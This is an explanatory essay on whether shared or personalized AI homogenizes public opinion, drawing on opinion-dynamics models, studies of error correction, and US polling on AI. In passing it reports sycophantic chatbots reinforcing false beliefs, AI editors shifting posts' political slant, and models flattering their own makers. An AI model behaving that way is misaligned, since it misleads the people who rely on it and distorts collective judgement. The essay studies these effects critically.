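The separate AIs only repeat each group's existing beliefs back to it, so they delay agreement but don't change what the groups eventually agree on. They avoid the damage done by an unrepresentative shared AI, but also miss the improvement a representative one brings.

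These groups do agree in the end, because their members keep talking to each other. With enough attachment to their own habits, people might never converge. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who each have a preferred style but partly adopt the style of the AI that helps them. If *c* is how far writers conform to the AI, and *g* is how far its updates follow the individual writer instead of the whole population, then the share of the original difference between two writers that survives is

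(1 − *c*) / (1 − *gc*)

When writers conform strongly (*c* = 0.8) to a shared AI (*g* = 0), 20% of the difference between their styles remains. Retraining the AI on their writing changes the style they converge towards, but not this percentage. With half-personalized AI, 33% of the difference remains. With fully personalized AI, each writer and their AI settle into a separate equilibrium, and all of the difference remains. In simulations of 100 writers, diversity on the researchers' scale rose from 0.057 with no personalization to 0.171 with full personalization.

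Thejaswi and colleagues analyze features such as word choice and sentence structure, not ideas or reasoning, so applying their result to beliefs is only an analogy. If people treated their opinions as the writers in that analysis treat their style, personalized AI would preserve a society's disagreements but not widen them, since the share of disagreement that survives can never exceed 100%.

The analogy between writing style and belief also fails because beliefs can be false. A writer loses nothing by keeping an unusual style, but someone who keeps a false belief has missed a correction, and a sycophantic chatbot may make them more confident in it.

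### Would new evidence correct a shared mistake?

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people receive information once, at the start. Real people keep learning new things, but Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this may not help, because an AI and its users can mistake each other's confidence for evidence.

Everyone in their model, including the AI, measures the same unknown quantity again in every round. Users also add the AI's confidence to their own, discounted by their trust in it (*λ₂*), and the AI adds each user's confidence, discounted by its trust in them (*λ₁*). Users treat the AI as an independent source, although it learned part of what it tells them from them. With *n* users, the group locks in a false belief if

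*n* × *λ₁* × *λ₂* > 1

Suppose there are 100 users and both trust levels are 0.11. If every user becomes one unit more confident, the AI gains 11 units, and each user then gets 1.21 units back. New measurements add the same amount of confidence each round, but the recycled confidence grows by 21% on every trip, so errors from the first few rounds eventually outweigh all later evidence. At trust levels of 0.09, each unit comes back as 0.81, so the recycled confidence shrinks on every trip and later evidence outweighs the early errors. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, the group settled on a false value every time the product of the number of users and the two trust levels was 1.1, and approached the truth when it was 0.9.

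A false value here means any value other than the exact truth. The theorem doesn't show that the remaining error is large, and with many users and independent errors it could be tiny. The condition is also probably harder to meet than it looks. With a hundred million users, it seems to require almost no trust, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people and AI models give each individual less weight as a group grows. They also acknowledge that the model omits forces such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people.

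To look for such a loop in real use, the researchers analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards on each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, the effect on variety could have been due to chance. The concepts people write about to a chatbot can also change without their beliefs changing.

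Somebody also has to collect the new evidence. Alan Rogers, an American anthropologist, simulated a changing world in which people either make the effort to investigate it themselves or copy others without that effort. Copiers do better than investigators while copying is rare. As it spreads, more people copy outdated information, until copiers do no better than investigators and the population is no better off than if nobody copied. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adds an AI to the simulation. According to a summary in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), the AI tracks the population's average belief and the paradox remains. It disappears if people whose copied belief fails can override the AI and investigate.

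The case for slow updating is also weaker when the facts change, because an AI that mostly keeps its first output will go on repeating what people believed before.

### What if people never fully agree?

In DeGroot's model, a connected population always reaches a consensus, which real populations rarely do. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes two standard alternatives. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people always keep some attachment to their original opinion. In bounded-confidence models, they listen only to people whose views are close enough to their own, so the population can split into lasting clusters.

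*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model to study an AI that edits the messages people send each other. The researchers first asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models mostly shifted the posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

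In the simplest version of their model, the AI replaces an opinion *x* with *m* *x* + (1 − *m*) *ν*, where *ν* is the position it pulls towards. It acts like an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes their mind. If everybody gives their original opinion the same weight *k*, and influence between people is balanced, the eventual shift in average opinion is the shift from a single edit multiplied by

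(1 − *k*) / (*k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose average support for a policy is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each AI edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.8. One round of editing raises the average by 0.04. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, so average support eventually rises by almost 0.08. But an AI can move a whole population this way without homogenizing it. Two people who start 0.5 apart and hear the same mix of posts end up 0.15 apart whether or not an AI edits the posts.

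Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using an AI editor. The eventual shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect, the largest multiplier in the settings they tried. In the simple formula, a multiplier that high would require people to give their original opinion a weight of only about 0.1.

The platform can also influence which views an AI favours. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, which has Grok add context to posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion rights, most of its statements supported the post and 4% opposed it. The imbalance came largely from a line in X's instructions telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line,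 the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

Errors might also grow without limit. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model the size of a society's errors instead of its opinions. People amplify errors by sharing them, remove some by checking, and pass the rest to an AI that retrains on what they believe. Leaving out the regulatory filter that they go on to study, their equations imply that errors die out only if

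(1 − share removed by checking) × (human share of information × amplification + AI share) < 1

If people get half their information from AI and sharing multiplies errors by 1.5, the second bracket is 1.25. Errors then grow if people remove 10% of them each round (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.13) and shrink if they remove 25% (0.75 × 1.25 = 0.94). The equations are approximations for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show whether small errors would start to grow, but not how large they would become.

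### What if people change whom they trust?

Golub and Jackson call their model "rigid" because people never adjust the weight they give to others. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise hold everyone's reliance on AI constant, and suggest that future work let people choose it.

Refusing to use the AI would only partly protect people from its influence. If the minority in the worked example stops using it while the majority continues, the final belief falls from 0.832 to 0.799, still well above the 0.750 of a society without AI. This happens because members of the minority keep hearing from majority friends who use it.

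The result changes if people also stop trusting each other. A minority member who starts at 0 and ignores anyone more than half a point away would ignore both the majority at 1 and an AI at 0.9. Each group would then agree internally and ignore the other, much like the "two internal consensuses" in the variance table. People might also switch to chatbots that suit them, gradually replacing the shared AI with several. Whether a single AI makes a society uniform therefore depends partly on whether people with different views keep trusting it.

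### Simulated people in simulated discussions

Equations reduce a conversation to a number, so some researchers simulate the people with language models instead. Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano opinions taken from a Reddit forum and had them repeatedly consult an "authority", another copy that summarized what they all believed. On all four topics, the group's opinions lost most of their variety over 200 rounds and ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

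In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. The simulated people talked to one another for seven rounds, and in most versions they also consulted an AI told to agree, disagree or stay neutral. The table shows how much the AI changed average ratings on a five-point scale, compared with discussions without it.

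| AI | Mixed groups | Groups of similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no information about the user | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Disagreeing, no information about the user | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Disagreeing, with the user's profile | 0.21 | Larger than without the profile |

Agreeable AI had less effect than disagreeing AI, perhaps because people who already hold an extreme view have little room to move further. Access to the user's profile made both kinds more influential, but made no clear difference to neutral AI's influence. Grisold and Schneider think neutral AI had more effect among similar people because it interrupted their habit of reinforcing each other. If so, a shared and fairly neutral chatbot would do most to moderate the groups that hear the fewest outside views. But their measure records only the size of a change, so it can't by itself show that opinions became more moderate. The changes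 in the table are also all small, at about a fifth of a point or less.

The AI had a different role in each simulation, which would explain why consulting it led to extremes in one and apparently to moderation in the other. Qiu and colleagues' authority repeated the group's own opinions back to it with added prestige, whereas Grisold and Schneider's neutral AI offered a view that did not come from the group.

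The choice of language model may matter as much as the design. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that connected language models usually reach a consensus, as DeGroot's equation predicts, but that this consensus depends on the subject and the model's biases and hardly at all on the opinions they started with. A simulated public may therefore converge because the same language model is playing every person. Researchers could check for this by starting the same simulated group from opposite positions. If both versions end with the same opinions, the result probably reflects the language model more than how people influence one another.

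## Does noticing errors need disagreement or common ground?

In the models of whole populations, two groups could move closer together while their shared belief moved further from the truth. For a society to correct such an error, someone has to detect it, others have to hear about it, enough of them have to accept the correction, and institutions have to act on it.

The history of stomach ulcers includes all four. For decades, most doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, often combined with stress. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach (detection). He and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, published the finding a few years later (hearing), but many specialists thought bacteria could not live in the stomach. Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria and fell ill, but most doctors changed their minds only after other researchers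 repeated the pair's studies (acceptance). In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health advised doctors to give antibiotics to ulcer patients who carried the bacterium (action).

John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success. He couldn't find a journal to publish his results, and the authorities fined him.

Disagreement mainly helps people detect errors, because those who already doubt a belief have a reason to check it. The other steps rely more on common ground, meaning shared sources, shared standards of evidence and enough trust to use them. People can have all of these and still hold different opinions.

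### Mill's case for dissent

Mill gave the classic argument for letting people disagree. Silencing an opinion deprives everyone else of the chance to correct their mistake if the opinion is true, and of the clearer understanding that comes from seeing a true belief challenged if it is false. He observed that people admit they can be wrong in general but seldom take precautions against being wrong about any particular belief. They rely instead on the agreement of "the world", which usually means their own party, church or class. He pointed out that an Anglican in London would have been a Buddhist or a Confucian if he had grown up in Peking.

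Mill considered the objection that governments must often act on uncertain beliefs, as when they raise taxes or go to war, so they may also ban opinions they consider false and dangerous. He replied that we are entitled to act on a belief only because others have had every opportunity to refute it, so a government that bans the opposing view removes its own best reason for confidence. He noted that even the Catholic Church heard a "devil's advocate" argue against candidates for sainthood before declaring them saints.

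This is an argument for the freedom to dissent, and a country can have that freedom even if nobody there holds the dissenting view it needs. The argument also depends on people being willing to listen. Mill thought that people correct their mistakes through discussion as well as experience, because few facts are clear without interpretation. He also thought that the people whose judgement deserves trust are those who habitually listen to their critics.

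### How much is a thousand opinions worth?

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority's opinion is good evidence. If each member of a jury is more likely than not to reach the right verdict, and the jurors make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of an 11-person jury is right 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury is right 98% of the time. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, larger juries do worse, and the majority of a 101-person jury is right just 2% of the time.

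If all 101 jurors take their verdict from one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads a headline in a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy. Nguyen adds a subtler version of the mistake. If you choose your friends because they believe in a certain diet, their agreement about the diet tells you very little, even if each came to believe in it independently.

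Most people's errors overlap only partly. Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
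|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, a thousand people count as about 10 independent people, and so do a million. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however large the crowd. Errors can be correlated even among people who never talk to each other. They may have used the same textbook or, like the language models that Kim and colleagues tested, had similar enough training to choose the same wrong answers.

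Shared blind spots do even more damage to detection. Suppose 20 people check a bridge design, each with a 5% chance of spotting a fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If all 20 use the same software and so share its blind spot, the chance is 5%. With four kinds of software and five checkers using each, it is 19%. One person who finds the fault can be enough, provided the others listen, whereas one correct person among 20 barely changes an average.

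Independent checkers also produce more false alarms. If each of the 20 also had a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a sound design, at least one would report a fault in about 64% of sound designs, and the engineers would learn nothing from an alarm. Someone has to examine the warnings and decide which to believe, as readers of the early warnings about COVID-19 found.

### Should people make up their minds alone?

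Discussion tends to make people's errors more correlated, but experiments give mixed results on whether groups do better when everyone decides alone. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that when people saw each other's estimates, their estimates became less varied but the group did not become more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that discussion improved a group's estimate when influence was spread evenly, but not reliably when one person was at the centre of the network. That fits what Golub and Jackson proved about DeGroot learning.

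Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tried combining the two in 2018 with more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Members of a group could correct one another, but the groups did not confer, so one group's mistake did not spread to the rest.

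### When should a community stop arguing?

A community can also stay wrong because everyone has stopped trying the alternative. For example, doctors might be choosing between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better and shares the results with some of the others. If an unlucky run of results convinces all of them that the new treatment is worse, they stop using it and get no further evidence that could correct them.

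The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated communities like this in papers from 2007 and 2010. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the community agreed sooner but was wrong more often than when each member saw only two neighbours' results. With fewer links, a run of misleading results affected only a few people while others kept testing. Zollman concluded that such communities need transient diversity, meaning that opinions differ long enough for people to test the alternatives before they agree. Stubbornness can also produce this diversity, but communities that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

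*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), found that fewer links help only when the problem is hard. In Zollman's simulations, the treatments worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. With six researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the sparse network's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and almost disappeared at 53%. Larger communities also gained little from having fewer links. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the sparse one in all of them, but the sparse network took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

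Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting communication is poor advice, because a community can't know beforehand whether its problem is hard enough for that to help. The community would do better to collect more data, or to have some members keep testing the option they think is worse. Temporary disagreement was useful across the models the researchers considered.

Other research supports this more general point. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, reluctance to change, garbled communication and many other factors help teams by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available.

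Ulcer research used to be the standard historical example of a community that agreed too soon. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show such bacteria well. In the usual account, his study was so widely read that researchers gave up on the bacterial theory of ulcers for decades.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this against 162 English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid, so most researchers had probably dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read mistake has more readers who might notice it. In this case, an earlier paper had already warned about the staining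 method, and Palmer cited it, but the warning had no effect. Several researchers also saw bacteria in ulcer patients but assumed that they were harmless or had arrived after the ulcer.

### Does diversity beat ability?

The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page published the best-known theorem in favour of varied groups in 2004. In their model, people look for the best solution to a problem by taking turns to improve on the one they have. Four conditions apply:

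- Nobody ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
- Nobody can find the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the wider population could improve on it.
- One type of problem solver does better on average than any other.

If the pool of people and the groups drawn from it are large enough, then a randomly chosen group will almost certainly outperform a group of the pool's best individuals. In a very large pool, the best individuals are nearly identical, so they all get stuck in the same places. For example, ten inspectors who each recognize the same eight of ten kinds of fault will still recognize only eight together, while five weaker inspectors who recognize four kinds each could cover all ten.

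The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page had assumed their conclusion. Their conditions guarantee that a large enough random group contains someone who can improve on any imperfect solution, while the group of experts amounts to one person who sometimes gets stuck. It then takes little mathematics to show that the random group wins. Thompson also found a gap in the theorem's original statement and argued that random variation, rather than diversity, explained the mixed groups' success in Hong and Page's simulations.

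The theorem is still useful despite her criticism, because its conditions show when variety helps. Varied groups should do well if experts share a weakness that others lack, but the theorem can't show how often that happens. Patrick Grim and colleagues reported in 2019 that groups of the best performers did better once the simulated problems were less random and skill at one problem carried over to similar ones. Those conditions are probably closer to surgery or engineering, where a trained team does far better than a random group of strangers.

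The theorem also assumes that everyone shares what they find and recognizes a better solution. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose among candidates for student president. Each member knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, and most groups chose someone else, even though together they had all the relevant facts. Later studies found that groups spend much of their time discussing what everyone already knows. If so, one member's discovery can go unheard even among people who get on well.

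### When people see the same evidence and still disagree

People also have to believe each other's evidence. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes one assumption in the model of the two treatments. People trust a result less when it comes from someone whose beliefs differ from theirs, even though everyone wants the truth and sees everyone else's results.

Suppose that Jill hears about a result from Ian. Her new belief that the new treatment is better is

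*c* × (belief if the result is real) + (1 − *c*) × (belief if it is not)

where *c* is her confidence that the result is real. In the main version of the model,

*c* = 1 − min(1, *m* × *d*) × (1 − *e*)

*d* is the distance between their beliefs, *m* is how quickly distrust grows with distance, and *e* is how likely she thought such a result was before she heard about it. If *m* is 0, she trusts Ian completely. When *m* × *d* reaches 1, *c* equals *e*, so Ian's report doesn't change her belief. If *m* is 2, for example, she ignores anyone whose belief is at least 0.5 away from hers.

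Suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Ian starts with a belief of 0.6, tries it on ten patients and has seven successes, which raises his belief to 0.88. The table shows how the same result affects Jill with *m* at 2. (The first row is O'Connor and Weatherall's own example.)

| Jill's belief before | After, if she trusts Ian fully | After, with distrust | Distance from Ian afterwards |
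|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

If Jill starts at 0.3, she trusts Ian less than before but can still learn from him. If she starts at 0.2, her belief is now too far from his for her to take his results seriously, and she will stay at 0.27 unless a run of bad results lowers his belief again. With full trust, she would have passed 0.5 and started testing the new treatment herself.

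Without distrust, every simulated community eventually agreed, usually on the truth. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of communities agreed on the truth, 10% agreed on the false belief and 50% stayed split. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously because the results depend on the settings chosen. More distrust generally left more people with the false belief. When distrust was too weak for a permanent split (*m* = 1), agreement still took two or three times as long as it did without distrust. If people treated a report from someone with very different beliefs as evidence for the opposite conclusion, results were usually even worse.

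O'Connor and Weatherall compare this with the dispute over "chronic Lyme disease". Some doctors believe that Lyme infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that patients need months of treatment. Most think the lasting symptoms have other causes and point to trials in which long treatment did not help. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies. But the doctors who favor long treatment suspect their critics of serving insurance companies, and the critics regard them as quacks.

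Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) simulates people who hold several beliefs at once and decide whom to trust by comparing all of them. They tend to form factions that disagree about everything, even when the subjects are unrelated. A farmer who disagrees with a scientist about vaccines might also ignore the scientist's evidence about soil.

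Some distrust is sensible. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that published selected results to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Anyone who gave those results full weight would have been misled. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others', rather than people who hold different beliefs. This should work if most sources are independent, but if most share a mistake, people who follow the rule will distrust the few who are right, such as the Knight Ridder reporters who doubted the case for war in Iraq.

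These models show how distrust could split a community, but not how often it does. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) recommends similar caution about a related model, in which people prefer to act like their neighbours. That preference can also produce a lasting split, but many of the model's results change with its settings.

### Not hearing outsiders and not trusting them

Nguyen uses "epistemic bubble" for any network that leaves out relevant voices, whether through software or people's own choices, so a filter bubble is one kind of epistemic bubble. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders. The remedies differ because a person in a bubble has no reason to reject a missing fact and may accept it at once, while someone in an echo chamber may treat the same fact as another lie.

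An echo chamber can turn criticism into support. If a leader predicts that journalists will call the group a cult, and they do, members have some reason to trust the leader more. Nguyen gives the real example of Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. In 2016, a believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of an online forum concluded that he was a paid actor.

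People in bubbles and people in echo chambers also misjudge independence in opposite ways. Someone in a bubble may count ten friends who repeat one source as ten pieces of evidence, and so underestimate *r* in the formula for effective opinions. Someone in an echo chamber may overestimate *r* by treating thousands of climate scientists as one source, believing they all take orders from the same people.

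Nguyen argues that people in an echo chamber may be reasoning fairly well from what they have learned. Nobody can personally check the evidence for climate change, and even a climatologist relies on statisticians, chemists and programmers. Distrusting most of society can also be right, as it was for opponents of the Nazis in 1930s Germany. This makes echo chambers hard to identify from the inside.

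The distinction between bubbles and echo chambers also affects how to read the research on social media. Data showing that people come across opposing views are evidence against bubbles but provide little evidence about echo chambers. More rebuttals were therefore unlikely to persuade people who believed the 2020 election was stolen. Someone they already trusted would have had a better chance. For the same reason, O'Connor and Weatherall propose that a neutral group review the evidence on Lyme disease.

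### Acting together without agreeing

Even a correction that most people accept changes little until somebody acts on it, and people who accept the same facts may disagree about what to do. Henry Farrell and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that democracies handle this through organized publics, groups that recognize a common problem and work on it together over a long time. They think randomly chosen citizens' assemblies, which discuss one question and then disband, are a useful addition but can't replace parties, unions and movements. Losers accept a decision more readily when they expect to bargain with the same people again and might win next time.

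One of their examples is the American system for deciding which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early discussions of a new formula, but patients and donors' families later gained a say. The groups had different ideas of fairness and took ten years to agree on a formula. Not everyone was happy with it, but most could accept it.

Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural groups, childcare workers and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, many of its barbershops and some of its rural members supported the decision. The coalition survived, and in 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. Its organizers had been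 meeting for four hours every other Monday, so they had practice settling disputes.

These cases mostly involve conflicting interests, so they are only indirect evidence about correcting factual errors. They do show that people can act together without holding the same opinions. But strong organizations don't guarantee good results. Farrell and colleagues note that Germany's many civic associations helped the Nazis rise to power.

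### How each kind of society stays wrong

The following table combines the four steps. The detection figures of 64% and 5% come from the 20-checker example. Everyone within a hostile camp has the same blind spot, so the two camps amount to two checkers, and their chance of detection is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The other percentages are invented to show how the steps interact.

| Society | Detection | Hearing | Acceptance | Action | Chance of correction |
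|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and trusting | 64% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 47% |
| Varied and distrustful | 64% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Uniform and trusting | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 4% |
| Two hostile camps, each uniform | 10% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0.4% |

A uniform society canwell miss an error when its members' mistake comes from the same source and nobody is still testing the alternative. It can also miss one when dissenters keep quiet, as Tocqueville thought they did in America. It more easily notices mistakes that experience exposes. A bridge built to a bad formula may fall down even if nobody objected to the formula, but a mistake about a rare or distant danger can last much longer.

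A divided society fails to correct errors when each side distrusts the other enough to ignore its evidence, or when acting on a correction requires the consent of people who reject it. Two camps also provide much less variety of opinion than their arguments suggest. They may partly make up for that by checking each other's claims harder than their own. If each camp independently had a 20% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one would find it would be 36%. But rivalry does little to expose mistakes that both sides make.

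*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) offers some evidence that a society can have both varied opinions and contact between people who disagree. The study simulated 991 societies of 100 language-model characters each, who discussed politics and answered questions with known answers. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider range of opinions but were less divided into camps. Societies with more contact between characters who disagreed were also more accurate as a group. This is only a correlation across simulated societies, so it is weak evidence about people.

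A varied and trusting society can still fail if it has no good way to tell sound warnings from false ones. Trust helps false corrections spread faster as well as true ones, and if Braestrup was right about Vietnam, American journalists moved together from one mistake to another. People who disagree can also help check a proposed correction, which needs as much checking as the belief it would replace.

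## Which outcome makes errors about AI easier to notice?

AI is harder for the public to check than an ulcer treatment or a bridge. A person who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous is consulting a product of the AI industry, and some mistakes about AI may cause harm before anyone can see it. The public can also be too complacent and ignore a real danger, or too alarmed and give up something useful to avoid a danger that is tiny or doesn't exist.

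### Asking an AI about AI

In 2025, Steven Lehr and colleagues tested whether models favour their own makers. In word-association tasks, four widely used models overwhelmingly paired flattering words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. The preference vanished when the researchers used developer interfaces, through which the models often did not identify which product they were, and returned when the researchers supplied that information.

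In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Benaya Trabelsi and colleagues found that models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often when people asked for advice. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for similar jobs outside AI.

Neither study tested models' answers about AI's dangers, which could be slanted either way. Companies have a commercial reason to reassure customers, but the training text contains many stories about hostile machines, and some company leaders warn of the dangers themselves. A good audit would submit questions with known answers, some flattering to AI and some not, through ordinary users' accounts. If most of the errors favoured the industry, that would be evidence of a slant and not just of missing information.

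### Mistakes that show up late

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 became 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never great. Countries that did less, such as Italy, also had few failures, although they may have benefited from software that others had already repaired. A precaution that works prevents the failures that would have been the best evidence it was needed.

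AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

A warning can be reasonable even if the harm it predicts never happens. A precaution that removes a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is worth up to $10 billion, even though 99 times out of 100 the loss would not have happened anyway. To judge whether a warning was reasonable, people have to look at the evidence available at the time, which is difficult if the only record is a chatbot's current summary.

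### Are Americans divided about AI?

Worry about AI crosses party lines in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

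Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These answers don't show whether the public is too worried or too relaxed, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both truthfully call themselves very concerned.

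Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now more concerned. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, the parties were nearly even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, Republicans were at 49% and Democrats had risen to 56%.

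Other polls from 2026 give very different impressions of the gap. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI around the start of June. AP-NORC also asked about it in late September, in a poll that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September question about how serious the risks are.

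| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The two questions about pace are the most comparable. Their results could mean that Republicans became much less worried over the summer, but AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and YouGov's members volunteer, so the pollsters' methods may explain some of the difference. Only Pew repeated the same question, and the gap it found between the parties grew by much less. The parties are probably moving apart, but it isn't yet clear how fast.

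The change in government is a more likely reason than anything in the technology itself for Democrats becoming the more worried party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, before an administration that favours rapid development took office, and that Democrats have since turned sharply against the companies. Democrats have also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

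Still, AI is not yet a settled party issue. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to make human control of AI a priority, although they differ over the environment and competition with other countries. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of adults trusted neither, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans.

President Trump's statements about AI shifted during the autumn. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage, even after leaders of AI companies had called for one. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The Washington Examiner reported that he announced an AI task force on 4 October. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind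 guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump's tone changed more than his position on regulation. All the polls in the table came before his softer remarks, so we can't tell from them whether his supporters followed him. If Republicans become more worried over the winter without new evidence about AI, they will probably be responding to Trump.

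### Have chatbots made people complacent?

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, yet more adults expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. If chatbots reassure people about AI, the effect has been too weak to offset everything else they hear. Concern already outweighed excitement in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots can't have started the worry.

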